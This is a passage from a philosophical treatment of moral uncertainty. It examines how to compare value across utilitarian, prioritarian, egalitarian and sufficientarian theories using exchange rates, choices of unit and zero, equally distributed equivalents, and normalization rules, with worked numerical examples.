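Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, looks for agreement about what is valuable instead of agreement about ratios. In his main example, Clara is certain that pleasure is good in itself but unsure whether beauty is too. She divides her credence between a theory that values only pleasure and one that values both. Tarsney calls a unit of pleasure a hedon, and an aestheton is the amount of beauty that is worth one hedon if beauty has value at all. If Clara's credence in the pleasure-only theory is *p*, the expected value of an option is

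hedons + (1 − *p*) × aesthetons

Clara has no doubts about the value of pleasure, so pleasure can serve as the common unit. Tarsney argues only that some pairs of theories have such a unit, and that the difficulty of comparing other pairs is no reason to give up hedging where it is possible.

This works well for utilitarianism and pluralist egalitarianism, since both scores include total well-being. If total well-being is equally valuable on both theories, the hedger can average the scores without rescaling them, which gives an egalitarian score with a penalty of (1 − *p*)λ. In the three-person example, equal credences reduce the penalty from 3 to 1.5, which is why MEC recommends B.

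Even here, the comparison depends on what the egalitarian believes as well as on how they rank outcomes. As noted earlier, for three people, weights of 3, 1 and −1 from the worst off to the best off give the same ranking. If an egalitarian's view consisted only of these weights, it would not include total well-being as a separate value shared with a utilitarian.

Prioritarians have no separate term for total well-being either. They agree with utilitarians that well-being matters, but this doesn't settle the level at which a benefit matters equally on both theories. One way to create some common ground is to score an outcome by multiplying the number of people by the outcome's equally distributed equivalent, which is the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it. Utilitarians and prioritarians then give the same score to any outcome in which everyone is equally well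 off. The prioritarian scores in the example become 133.3 for A, 147 for B and 108 for C, and at equal credences MEC chooses A over B by 150.7 to 148. But a prioritarian who values gambles by the expected sum of square roots would not accept these scores, because they imply different choices between gambles.

MacAskill and colleagues object that shared values can also produce contradictions. Someone might divide their credence equally between three theories. On the first, a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge; on the second, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty; and on the third, a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure. If each good had the same value on every theory that included it, a unit of pleasure would be worth two units of pleasure.

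Tarsney answers that a good keeps its value across theories only if other things are equal. A person who thinks the trade-offs differ needs a further belief to explain why a good is worth more on one theory than on another. MacAskill and colleagues say this begs the question, because a sceptic denies that anyone needs beliefs about how values compare across theories. The objection is fair if Tarsney is trying to refute the sceptic, but it matters less to someone like Clara, who already believes pleasure is equally valuable on both of her theories.

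### Amplified theories

MacAskill and colleagues think two theories can rank the options the same way in every choice, including choices between gambles, and still imply different stakes. They call one theory an amplified version of another if all its differences in choiceworthiness are larger by the same factor.

Their main example is Sophie, who at first believes that everyone's welfare matters but that her relationships give the welfare of her family and friends extra value. She then comes to think that everyone's welfare matters equally. She might conclude that relationships add no value, so her family matters less than she had thought, or that she stands in a similar relationship to all human beings, so strangers matter more than she had thought. The two resulting theories rank all options identically but give different reasons for helping a stranger. It would also be fitting for Sophie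 to feel disappointed at the loss of her family's special value in the first case, and connected to strangers in the second.

A sceptic could grant all this and still deny that the theories differ in how strong the reasons are. MacAskill and colleagues explain the difference in strength by analogy with physical quantities such as mass. Some philosophers think that an object's mass is a property it has in itself, and not just a matter of being heavier or lighter than other objects. If so, everything could have been twice as massive, with all the proportions unchanged. MacAskill and colleagues argue that each option could similarly have its own amount of choiceworthiness, on a scale that applies to every theory.

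If this is right, many prioritarian theories use the square root, one for each value of *k*. The prioritarian who adds concern for the worse off holds a different theory from the one who takes it away from the better off, and we have to decide how much credence to give each. We can't measure choiceworthiness as we can measure mass. MacAskill and colleagues suggest relying on the usual methods of ethics, such as intuitions about cases and theoretical arguments. They think it is clearly more plausible that a healthy year for a typical person in a rich country is worth about the same on both theories than that it is worth a million times as much on the prioritarian one.

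That seems right, but it leaves a wide range of rates. If a typical person in a rich country is at level 80, equal weights at that level make *k* about 18, and a hedger with equal credences chooses A. If the typical person is at level 100, *k* is 20 and the hedger chooses B.

### Averaging over exchange rates

MacAskill and colleagues do not see it as a problem that no single exchange rate stands out, because a person can divide their credence among several rates and then maximise expected choiceworthiness (MEC). However, the average over those rates can depend on which theory's unit is used to express them.

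Suppose someone divides their credence equally between utilitarianism and prioritarianism, and thinks that *k* is equally likely to be 4 or 40. A prioritarian unit is then worth either 4 or 40 utilitarian units, which is 22 on average. This is above 19, so the hedger chooses B. If we instead measure a utilitarian unit in prioritarian units, it is worth either 1/4 or 1/40, which is 0.1375 on average. One prioritarian unit is then worth 1 / 0.1375, or about 7.3, utilitarian units, which is below 19, so the hedger chooses A.

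| | If *k* = 4 | If *k* = 40 | Average | Effective *k* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the utilitarian unit | 4 | 40 | 22 | 22 | B |
| Fix the prioritarian unit | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.1375 | 7.3 | A |

The same discrepancy arises whenever someone gives credence to more than one rate, and fixing the utilitarian unit always gives the higher effective *k*. The geometric mean, about 12.6 here, is the same whichever unit is fixed. But using it would mean no longer maximizing an expected value, and it needs its own justification.

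The problem resembles the two-envelope paradox. You hold one of two sealed envelopes, one of which contains twice as much money as the other. The other envelope contains either twice or half as much as yours, so it might seem to be worth 1.25 times as much on average. But the same reasoning would apply if you held the other envelope, so it must be wrong. The mistake is to use the amount in your envelope as the unit, since that amount differs between the two possibilities. If we count in pounds and suppose that the envelopes hold £10 and £20, each is worth £15 on average.

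Brian Tomasik's essay *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* (Reducing Suffering) describes the same effect in comparisons between animals. If small brains might matter as much as large ones, small animals seem to dominate the calculation because there are so many of them. But one can also argue that more is at stake if large brains matter much more. Tomasik thinks the paradox has no solution under moral uncertainty, because there is no common unit, like the pound, for comparing different theories.

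A universal scale would be such an equivalent, and anyone who believes in one can reply that the two rows of the table describe people with different beliefs. Someone who knows how much is at stake on the utilitarian theory and is unsure only about prioritarianism should fix the utilitarian unit, and someone in the reverse position should fix the prioritarian unit. So choosing a unit requires deciding whether a rate of 40 instead of 4 would mean that the worse off matter more than you thought, or that total well-being matters less. This is much the same question as whether prioritarians add concern or take it away. Spreading credence over exchange rates does not help someone who could not already answer it.

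The average is also very sensitive to extreme rates. Suppose the hedger fixes the utilitarian unit and is almost certain that *k* is 4. Moving 2 in 100,000 of their prioritarian credence to a rate of 1,000,000 raises the average to about 24 and changes the choice from A to B. MacAskill and colleagues defend giving high-stakes theories such influence. They point out that, before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This hypothesis would have dominated any calculation of expected value, but that was no reason to think the destruction of the planet would be less bad. However, physicists could investigate Teller's hypothesis by calculation, while it is unclear what could show that *k* is not 1,000,000.

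### Starting from the decision

Ross also proposed inferring *k* from judgements about what a morally uncertain person should do. Suppose you are sure that someone with only 30 per cent credence in prioritarianism, and the rest in utilitarianism, should choose B over A. Then *k* must be at least 44.3, because MEC would otherwise recommend A. MacAskill and colleagues object that this reverses the explanation, because we work out what someone should do from what is at stake. If someone with 20 per cent credence in strong duties to the global poor should give money away, that is because so much is at stake if those duties exist.

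Stefan Riedener accepts the order of explanation that they reject. On his constructivist account, comparisons between theories depend on the people who are uncertain and result from ideal deliberation about what to do, guided by epistemic norms such as not revising your beliefs more than necessary. This avoids positing abstract amounts of choiceworthiness, but it may let the exchange rate depend on a person's history. A lifelong utilitarian who comes to take prioritarianism seriously might keep their view of how much a benefit at level 100 matters, which makes *k* 20. A lifelong prioritarian who comes to take utilitarianism seriously might keep their view of how much a benefit at level 4 matters, which makes *k* 4. With equal credences, one would choose B and the other A. Riedener could accept this for individuals, but a committee that included both would still have no common rate.

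Makins replaces each theory's own values with the decision-maker's desires. An option's score under a theory is how much the decision-maker would want that option if the theory were true. The scores share a single scale because all the desires belong to one person. But as Makins accepts, someone who would not care much about the badly off even if prioritarianism were true can then give that theory little weight without being irrational. That may be tolerable in an account of individual rationality, but it is an odd basis for dividing benefits on behalf of other people.

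Jennifer Rose Carr (2020) tries to avoid the problem by having a person divide their credence between evaluative hypotheses rather than complete theories, and then maximize expected value. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, replies that value comparisons need justification whether or not they are between theories.

The weights on benefits show why, because their average depends on which benefit you use as the unit. Suppose you give equal credence to two hypotheses, that a small benefit at level 4 matters as much as one at level 100, and that it matters 5 times as much. The average is 3, which is the ratio for a hedger with *k* = 20. If you instead measure the benefit at level 100 relative to the one at level 4, the ratios are 1 and 1/5, which average 0.6. The benefit at level 4 then matters only about 1.7 times as much, as it does for a hedger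 with *k* = 4. Aboodi argues that people can still use Carr's method but need a justified way to compare values across their hypotheses.

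## How do the unit and the zero of well-being affect the weighting?

A hedger who cannot justify any exchange rate might add the two theories' scores as they stand. This sets *k* at 1, which at equal credences leads to choosing A in the three-person example. But the levels of 100, 64 and 4 depend on the chosen unit of well-being, and another unit can reverse the result.

### Changing the unit

Suppose we measure well-being in a unit 400 times larger. Every level becomes 400 times smaller, so the levels in A are now 0.25, 0.16 and 0.01, although nobody's life has changed. The utilitarian difference between A and B also shrinks by a factor of 400, but the square-root difference shrinks by a factor of only 20, the square root of 400.

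| | Old unit | Unit 400 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian preference for A over B | 19 | 0.0475 |
| Prioritarian preference for B over A | 1 | 0.05 |
| Average of the two scores for A | 94 | 0.71 |
| Average of the two scores for B | 85 | 0.71125 |
| Choice | A | B |

Both theories still rank the options as before, and only the result of adding their scores changes. The choice switches once the new unit is more than 361 times the old one. A stronger priority for the worse off makes the sum more sensitive to the unit. If g is −1/*w*, a unit 10 times larger is enough to switch the choice.

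In *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*, the legal scholar Matthew Adler holds that if two measures of well-being contain the same information, the ranking of outcomes should not depend on which one we use. The utilitarian and the square-root prioritarian both satisfy this principle when the unit changes, but someone who hedges between them by adding their raw scores violates it.

In *Utils and Shmutils*, Nebel (2021) explains how to avoid such failures. He treats a level of well-being as a quantity with a unit, like a mass or a length, and not as a bare number. A tree that doubles in height every year grows by a factor of 2 to the power of *t* only if *t* is the time in years. Measuring time in months requires adjusting the formula, but this does not make the year the only correct unit of time.

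The exchange rate must also change with the unit, because it converts square roots of well-being into well-being. A rate of 20 in the old unit is a rate of 1 in the unit 400 times larger, and a hedger who makes the conversion chooses B either way. Unit dependence is therefore no objection to hedging itself, but it does show that setting *k* at 1 is not neutral. At a rate of 1, a small benefit is equally important on both theories when it goes to someone with a quarter of a unit of well-being. That is a life with almost no well-being if the old unit is used, but a life at level 100 on the old scale if the larger unit is used.

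If the three people's lives all actually became twice as good, with the unit unchanged, the utilitarian would prefer A by 38 and the prioritarian would prefer B by about 1.41. The hedger with *k* = 20 would then switch from B to A. This hedger satisfies a condition that *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* calls Decreasing Inequality Aversion, under which an unequal outcome that is better than an equal one stays better if everyone's level rises in the same proportion.

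Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, would count the switch as a defect. They think multiplying every level by the same number should never change a ranking, because it preserves all the information about levels, differences and ratios. If they are right, averaging two acceptable theories produces an unacceptable one. Nebel replies that they confuse halving the unit with doubling everyone's well-being. We find this convincing. Nobody's life improves when the unit shrinks, so the ranking should stay the same, but that is no reason for it to stay the same when everyone's life improves.

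### Moving the zero

Lowering the zero by 100 while keeping the old unit adds 100 to every level, again without benefiting anyone. The utilitarian still prefers A by 19, but the square-root prioritarian reverses their preference.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Levels from the old zero | 100, 64, 4 | 64, 49, 36 |
| Sum of square roots | 20 | **21** |
| Levels from the lower zero | 200, 164, 104 | 164, 149, 136 |
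| Sum of square roots | **37.15** | 36.67 |

A small benefit to the worst-off person in A counts 5 times as much as the same benefit to the best-off person when well-being is measured from the old zero, but only 1.4 times as much when it is measured from the lower zero. A factor of 1.4 is too small to justify B's smaller total.

Lowering the zero by a little over 17 makes the prioritarian switch away from B. A smaller reduction can still affect a hedger. If the zero falls by 10, the prioritarian prefers B by only 0.23, and a hedger with equal credences chooses B only if *k* is above about 81, instead of 19.

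Adler and Treich state the general result that a utilitarian ranking stays the same under any change of unit and zero that applies to everyone, while no prioritarian ranking stays the same under all such changes. To apply utilitarianism to a fixed population, we only need to know how the sizes of people's gains and losses compare. A prioritarian, or anyone with some credence in prioritarianism, needs to know more about how well off people are.

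### Two families of prioritarian function

Prioritarians can choose which kind of extra information to rely on. With the Atkinson functions, the priority of one person over another depends on the ratio between their levels of well-being. Changing the zero alters this ratio, but changing the unit does not.

With the Kolm–Pollak functions, which take their name from the economists Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak, priority depends on the gap between the two levels. Their formula is

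g(*w*) = −e^(−β*w*)

where e is about 2.718 and β is a positive number that sets the degree of priority. Adding 100 to every level multiplies every term by the same factor, so the ranking stays as it was and no zero is necessary. The parameter β, however, is an amount per unit of well-being. At β = 0.01, a Kolm–Pollak prioritarian narrowly prefers B to A (−1.838 against −1.856). Someone who switches to a unit 10 times larger has to raise β to 0.1, and would wrongly arrive at A by leaving it at 0.01.

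The table shows how many times as much a small benefit counts if it goes to the worse off of two people.

| Levels compared | Atkinson, γ = ½ | Kolm–Pollak, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 100 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 104 and 200 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 400 and 10,000 | 5 | about 5 × 10⁴¹ |

Nebel illustrates the difference with an example from Kolm. The agreement that ended the French strikes of May 1968 raised everyone's pay by the same percentage, so labourers on £80 a month gained £10 and executives on £800 gained £100. People who measure inequality by ratios see no change, but radicals at the time saw a large increase.

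Hedging with a Kolm–Pollak function makes the choice depend on the zero again. If β is 0.01, *k* is 1,500 and the credences are equal, the prioritarian preference for B is worth 27.5 utilitarian units, more than the 19 in favour of A, so the hedger chooses B. If the zero falls by 100 and *k* stays at 1,500, the preference is worth only 10.1 and the hedger chooses A. The sum of the two theories' scores depends on the zero even though neither theory does, just as adding utilitarian and square-root scores created a dependence on the unit. As before, conversion removes the dependence, and here the hedger has to multiply *k* by e.

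### What could fix a zero?

An Atkinson prioritarian cannot treat the zero of well-being as a convention. Adler and Treich call it a point of absolute priority, because the weight on a small benefit grows without limit as a person's well-being approaches it. If a hedger has any positive credence in such a theory, the weight she gives small benefits also grows without limit near zero.

Adler and Treich show how much the choice of zero matters with a case in which well-being is the logarithm of consumption. If one person consumes £1,000 a year and another consumes £10,000, a utilitarian values an extra pound 10 times as much when it goes to the poorer person, wherever the zero is. A prioritarian who sums the square roots of people's well-being values it about 14 times as much if the zero is at £100 a year, and about 48 times as much if it is at £900.

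The zero could be set at a life of neutral value, which is neither worth living nor worth not living. This level has the advantage of being meaningful independently of any theory of distribution, and it also matters when the number of people varies. But it seems an odd level at which to give people absolute priority, since some lives are much worse than neutral.

Another candidate for the zero is a life in which basic needs are only just met. Adler and Treich suggest a similar zero for consumption, at or below subsistence, which is the least that can keep a person alive. They choose it so that no one's level is negative, but concede that such a low zero may have counterintuitive implications for comparisons between other lives. A zero based on basic needs works less well for well-being as a whole. Someone with enough food and shelter to survive can still be in constant pain, and their well-being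 may then be below zero.

The Atkinson formulas fail for negative levels of well-being. If γ is ½, the formula uses square roots, and a negative number has no real square root, so a single person below zero leaves the whole outcome without a score. Other values of γ give perverse scores. If γ is 3, a person at −10 scores higher than a person at −1, so the theory favours making miserable people more miserable. If γ is ⅔, two people at 0 and −9 rank above two at −1 and −8, so the theory favours taking from the worse off to give to the better off.

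Nebel points out that we cannot avoid this problem by applying the formulas only where everyone's life is worth living. A decision-maker would have to be certain that no member of society has, or could come to have, a life worth not living, and nobody can be certain of this. Setting the zero at the worst possible life would help only if a worst possible life existed, but for any terrible life we can imagine another with more suffering.

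Moving the zero to the lowest level that anyone would reach under the available options also fails, because adding an option that nobody would take can then change the choice between the others. Suppose Ann and Bob are equally miserable, and we can benefit both by 1 unit or Bob alone by 3. If we count from their present level, benefiting both scores higher on the square-root view, by 2 to 1.73. Now add a third option that would make each of them 100 units worse off. If we count from that new low, benefiting Bob alone scores higher, by 20.15 to 20.10.

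The trouble is not peculiar to Atkinson's formulas. Nebel proves that no prioritarian ranking can cover both positive and negative levels if multiplying every level by the same number must leave the ranking unchanged:

1. Start with four people at 0. By continuity, there is some loss *x* such that raising one person to 1 and lowering another to −*x* leaves the outcome exactly as good.
2. If doubling every level changes no ranking, raising one person to 2 and lowering another to −2*x* is also exactly as good as leaving everyone at 0.
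3. Two Pigou–Dalton transfers turn 2, −2*x*, 0, 0 into 1, −*x*, 1, −*x*. This last outcome must therefore be better than everyone at 0.
4. But it is just the change from step 1 made twice, for two separate pairs of people. By separability it must be exactly as good as everyone at 0, which contradicts step 3.

Kolm–Pollak prioritarians avoid this conclusion because they reject the assumption in step 2. Nebel does not endorse their functions, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to reject an otherwise attractive theory only because it contains a constant like β. Either family works in the three-person example, where everyone is above zero. For a public authority that cannot rule out lives worth not living, the Kolm–Pollak functions seem safer, although the last row of the table above shows how extreme their priority to the worse off becomes when gaps in well-being are large.

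### Matching the theories at a chosen level

With the function and the zero in place, a hedger can set *k* by naming a life at which a small benefit should matter equally on both theories. For the square root, matching at level *m* gives

*k* = 2√*m*

so the rates of 20 and 4 used earlier match the theories at levels 100 and 4. Because this method names a life instead of a number, it gives the same choices in every unit. The table shows the weight that a hedger with equal credences puts on a small benefit, compared with a weight of 1 for a utilitarian.

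| Recipient's level | Matched at 4 (*k* = 4) | Matched at 100 (*k* = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 25 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 400 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

Matching at a high level gives the prioritarian theory more influence over the result, which favours the badly off. Matching at a low level gives it little influence, so the hedger stays close to utilitarianism and the better off are favoured by comparison. In the three-person example, a hedger with equal credences chooses B only if the matching level is above 90.25.

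As MacAskill and colleagues note, no level of well-being stands out. A committee could avoid inventing a number by using the average level in its society. But if that average rose from 80 to 100, the committee would switch from A to B for the same three people because strangers had become better off.

The weights still depend on the zero after matching. Suppose a hedger matches at a life at level 100, and a benefit to a person at level 4 then counts 3 times as much as it does for a utilitarian. If the hedger lowers the zero by 100 and matches at the same life, that benefit counts only 1.2 times as much. But with a Kolm–Pollak function, matching at a named life gives the same weights wherever the zero is.

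### The equally distributed equivalent as a common currency

Instead of naming one life, a hedger can return to the equally distributed equivalent, which makes the theories agree about every equal distribution. Atkinson introduced it in 1970, and for a prioritarian it is

EDE = g⁻¹((g(*w*₁) + … + g(*w*ₙ)) / *N*)

where g⁻¹ undoes the transformation. In A, the average of the square roots is 20/3, and squaring it gives about 44.4. The prioritarian thinks A exactly as good as everyone at 44.4, which is worth 133.3 in total for three people.

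The same question can be asked of the other theories in the example. The egalitarian scores need no conversion, because an equal distribution has no gaps to subtract. For a sufficientarian, A is as good as an outcome with everyone at 34, because both have a total shortfall of 45.

| Number of people × EDE | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | **168** | 149 | 108 |
| Prioritarian | 133.3 | **147** | 108 |
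| Egalitarian | −24 | 93 | **108** |
| Sufficientarian | 102 | **134** | 108 |

All four theories value C at 108, because everyone is equally well off in it. The table also shows that an inequality penalty of 3 is severe, since an egalitarian who accepts it considers A no better than an outcome in which everyone is at level −8.

The prioritarian now prefers B by about 13.7, so MEC recommends B over A only if the credence in utilitarianism is below about 0.42. In this choice, the method works like an exchange rate of 13.7, or like matching at about level 47, which favours the worse off less than matching at 100 but more than matching at 4. The values keep their proportions when the unit changes. The square-root values still depend on the zero, but moving the zero only shifts the equivalents for Kolm–Pollak functions by the same amount.

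The drawback of this method is that the averaged ranking violates separability. Suppose two people could be at 100 and 4 or at 49 and 36, while a third person is unaffected. If the third person is at 64, the levels are the same as in A and B, and a hedger with equal credences prefers 100 and 4, because the utilitarian advantage of 19 is larger than the prioritarian disadvantage of 13.7. If the third person is at 400, the prioritarian disadvantage rises to 21.7 and the hedger prefers 49 and 36. The third person's level doesn't affect how either theory ranks these outcomes, but it affects the averaged ranking because it changes the point at which the method matches the theories. With a very large number of unaffected people at level 81, the exchange rate would be close to 18, and with the same number at 100 it would be close to 20.

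This hedger is therefore not a prioritarian, unlike one who averages the sums with a fixed *k*. Adler and Norheim (2022), in *Introduction*, treat separability as the formal expression of Parfit's distinction between prioritarians and egalitarians. By that test, the hedger ranks outcomes as an egalitarian would, despite having no credence in egalitarianism.

Welfare economists have met the same problem in work on risk. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) argues for ranking risky policies by their expected equally distributed equivalent. This method averages across possible outcomes, as the hedger averages across theories. Adler objects that the ranking of two policies can then depend on people whose prospects are the same under both. He prefers the expected sum of transformed well-being levels, mainly because it lets analysts ignore unaffected people, but he allows that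 others may reasonably disagree.

*Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) proves that if the well-being of the dead must not affect the ranking, the only possible criteria of Fleurbaey's kind are utilitarian ones and a special multiplicative form. The multiplicative form allows any degree of aversion to inequality, but only if people's levels of well-being stay within certain limits.

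For sufficientarians, a distribution has no unique equally distributed equivalent when everyone is above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 49 and three people are at 60, 80 and 100. Nobody has a shortfall, so on the total-shortfall view it would be just as good for everyone to be at 49, 70 or 700. A sufficientarian could stipulate the lowest of these levels, 49, but would then assign a value of 147 (three times 49) to a distribution with everyone at 100, which the utilitarian values at 300. The two theories would no longer agree about equal distributions, and that agreement was the reason for using the measure.

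Strict sufficientarianism, in the version set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on prioritarianism, has the opposite problem. It uses well-being above the threshold only to break ties. If one person is at 40 and two are at 100, the outcome ties with everyone being at about 46 when only well-being below the threshold counts, and the tie-break makes it better because two people are well above the threshold. But it is worse than everyone being at any even slightly higher level, so no equal distribution is exactly as good.

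## Does giving every theory an equal say settle the matter?

A different kind of method ignores what the theories are about and looks only at their scores. It rescales each theory so that its scores are as spread out as every other theory's. Ted Lockhart proposed such a rule in *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). Under his Principle of Equity among Moral Theories, the best available option counts as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. If CW(*o*) is a theory's score for option *o*, the rescaled score is

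(CW(*o*) − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

which runs from 0 to 1. A theory that is indifferent between all the options has no range to divide by, so the rule leaves it alone.

In the three-person example, the utilitarian scores have a range of 60 (from 108 to 168) and the prioritarian scores have a range of 3 (from 18 to 21). Setting *k* to 60 / 3 = 20 makes the ranges equal. At equal credences, B then beats A by 0.842 to 0.833. A credence in utilitarianism above about 51.3 per cent would reverse the result.

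Lockhart defended his rule by analogy with elections, which count every qualified voter's ballot equally however strongly the voter feels. The economist Amartya Sen had already doubted this kind of fairness in comparisons between people in 1970. He pointed out that giving each person's worst alternative 0 and the sum of all their utilities 1 is just as symmetrical. Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, likewise calls Lockhart's rule arbitrary, because one could as easily equalize the distance between the best option and the average one.

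### The case for equal variance

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, think there is a principled way to choose a rule. The rule should give theories an equal say, so that theories with equal credence have equal influence over decisions. They argue that Lockhart's rule fails this test.

Suppose someone has 1 per cent credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99 per cent in a utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. If both theories are given the same range over all possible options, a lie is as bad on the first theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the second. This person could not even lie to a murderer to save their family. Matching the ranges ignores the fact that the ban puts nearly every option at one of two extremes, while utilitarianism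 puts most of them in between.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to equalize the variance, which is the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. The rescaled score is

(CW(*o*) − mean score) / standard deviation

where the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Over A, B and C it is about 25.04 for the utilitarian and 1.247 for the prioritarian, so *k* is about 20.1 and B again wins narrowly.

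Their first argument measures how far a theory is from complete indifference. It treats the theory's scores as the coordinates of a point, (168, 149, 108) for the utilitarian and (20, 21, 18) for the prioritarian. A theory with three equal scores would never affect a choice, so the distance to the nearest point with equal coordinates measures influence. The distances are 43.4 and 2.16. Their ratio is 20.1, the same as the ratio of the standard deviations, because this distance is always proportional to the standard deviation.

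The argument assumes that distance means straight-line distance. If distance means the largest gap in any one coordinate, the same reasoning supports equalizing the range, as Lockhart proposes. If it means the sum of the gaps, the reasoning supports equalizing the average distance from the median. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find the straight-line measure more natural but don't think this argument is enough by itself.

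Their second argument adapts the idea of voting power, the chance that one vote decides an election. Suppose we know nothing about how someone divides their credence among the theories, and we add a tiny amount to one of them.

1. The addition changes the choice between two options only if they were almost tied. The chance of a close enough tie is proportional to the difference between the theory's rescaled scores for the two options.
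2. If the choice does change, the improvement according to the theory is that same difference.
3. The expected improvement is therefore proportional to the square of the difference.
4. Averaged over all pairs of options, the squared difference is proportional to the variance. Theories have equal expected influence only if their variances are equal.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count both the chance of changing the decision and the size of the improvement, because a utilitarian cares more about deciding whether a million people die than about deciding whether someone suffers a pinprick. Someone who counted only the chance would stop at step 1 and equalize the average difference between two options. They tentatively favour variance because it is the only rule that both arguments can support.

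The proof also assumes that, before we look at the theories, every option is equally likely to be the one the rest of the person's credence favours. This assumption is poor for distributions of well-being, since hardly any theory would favour leaving everyone with nothing.

### An option that nobody would choose

We now add an option D that leaves all three people at 0. Its total and its sum of square roots are both 0, so the utilitarian and the prioritarian rank it last. The table shows how adding D changes the exchange rate under six rules, including those that Sen and Sepielli mentioned.

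| Quantity made equal | *k* with A, B and C | *k* with D added |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 20 | 8 |
| Variance | 20.1 | 7.6 |
| Best score minus mean | 19.75 | 9.9 |
| Mean minus worst score | 20.2 | 7.2 |
| Average distance from the median | 20 | 9.1 |
| Average difference between two options | 20 | 8.4 |

At equal credences, B wins if *k* is above 19, so every rule in the table selects B when D is not an option and A when it is. In this example, the list of options matters more than the choice of rule.

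This happens because a concave function puts most of a theory's spread among very bad outcomes. Raising three people from 0 to 36 covers 18 of the 21 points in the prioritarian's new range, but only 108 of the 168 in the utilitarian's. The prioritarian's preference for B over A is therefore less than 5 per cent of the prioritarian range, while the utilitarian's preference for A is 11 per cent of the utilitarian one. Under the range rule, adding an option with everyone at 34 would be enough to switch the choice to A, so the extra option need not be a catastrophe.

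Stuart Armstrong, who worked on these rules with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, writes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that any normalization will be sensitive to irrelevant alternatives if it respects the Pareto principle, applied here to theories instead of people, and does not let a single theory determine the result. He says of the search for a principled rule that "in a certain sense, this work failed".

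*Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness* (Leicht 2023) proposes a rule that gives each theory the same fixed sum of points, divided among the options in proportion to the theory's scores, which must not be negative. The scores for A, B and C add up to 425 for the utilitarian and 59 for the prioritarian, so *k* is about 7.2. Adding D changes neither sum, so *k* stays the same. But the rule depends on the zero point of each theory's scores, which an interval scale does not fix. If we count from the worst available option, the sums for A, B and C are 101 and 5, *k* is 20.2, and the choice changes from A to B.

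Option D does not weaken every rival of utilitarianism. The next table uses the range rule to compare utilitarianism with one other theory at a time. It shows the strength of the other theory's preference for B over A in utilitarian units. The utilitarian preference for A over B is 19 units.

| Theory paired with utilitarianism | Without D | With D |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritarian | 20 | 8 |
| Sufficientarian | 60 | 40 |
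| Egalitarian | 53 | 149 |

Egalitarianism gains influence because D contains no inequality. D's egalitarian score of 0 lies between A's −24 and C's 108, so adding D leaves the egalitarian range unchanged while almost tripling the utilitarian range. A disaster that left one person far better off than the others could instead widen the egalitarian range and reduce egalitarianism's influence.

### When nearly every option is adequate

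A sufficientarian's influence can become very large when there is little left to disagree about. Suppose the threshold is 49 and the options are these:

| | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 100, 100, 48 | 60, 60, 49 | 49, 49, 49 |
| Utilitarian total | 248 | 169 | 147 |
| Total shortfall | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The range rule makes the sufficientarian range of one unit of shortfall count as much as the utilitarian range of 101 units. At equal credences it selects G over F, although G leaves two people with 40 fewer units each and the third with only 1 more. The variance rule makes a unit of shortfall count as much as about 92 utilitarian units, and it also selects G. If a unit of shortfall counted the same as a unit of well-being, F would win easily.

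If the third person's level in F were 48.99, the shortfall would be only 0.01, but the rule would scale it up to fill the whole range, and G would still win. At 49, the sufficientarian would be indifferent between all three options, and F would win. The last hundredth of a unit is a tiny improvement according to both theories, yet it removes all of the sufficientarian's influence.

The range and variance rules can give sufficientarianism quite different weights when there are many options. Suppose there are 100 options with evenly spaced utilitarian totals, and some leave one person short by the same amount while the rest leave nobody short. Under the range rule, avoiding the shortfall always counts as much as moving from the lowest utilitarian total to the highest. Under the variance rule, it counts nearly three times as much as that move if only one option contains the shortfall, which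 favours the sufficientarian, but only about 0.58 times as much if half of them do, which favours the utilitarian.

### Normalizing over all possible options

The calculations so far used only the options available in one decision. Sen called such methods narrow, and called methods that cover all conceivable options broad. A broad method would use one exchange rate for every decision, so adding D could not change the rate.

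MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer the narrow version because nobody can tell where an option lies among all conceivable ones. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, who include two of the same philosophers, prefer the broad version. They accept that it is harder to use, but they are looking for a standard of correct choice, which need not also be a practical procedure.

One of their reasons is a proof that every narrow rule of this kind can give cyclical advice. With only two options, a narrow rule gives each theory's preferred option the same advantage, however strong the preference. The result depends only on how much credence favours each side. Suppose someone gives equal credence to the utilitarian, sufficientarian and egalitarian theories from the three-person example, and considers these options two at a time:

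| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 150, 130, 30 | 200, 49, 49 | 45, 45, 45 |
| Utilitarian total | **310** | 298 | 135 |
| Total shortfall | 19 | **0** | 12 |
| Egalitarian score | 70 | −4 | **135** |

X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each time with two theories in favour. The range rule selects Y when all three options are available, but would select X if Z were withdrawn. MacAskill and colleagues reply that cyclical choices across different decisions may not leave a person open to exploitation. But narrow rules can also recommend a series of choices that is worse on every theory, as Sepielli notes of Lockhart's principle. In the earlier case where a person's credences shift between Monday and Tuesday, any narrow rule recommends accepting both changes, as My Favourite Theory does.

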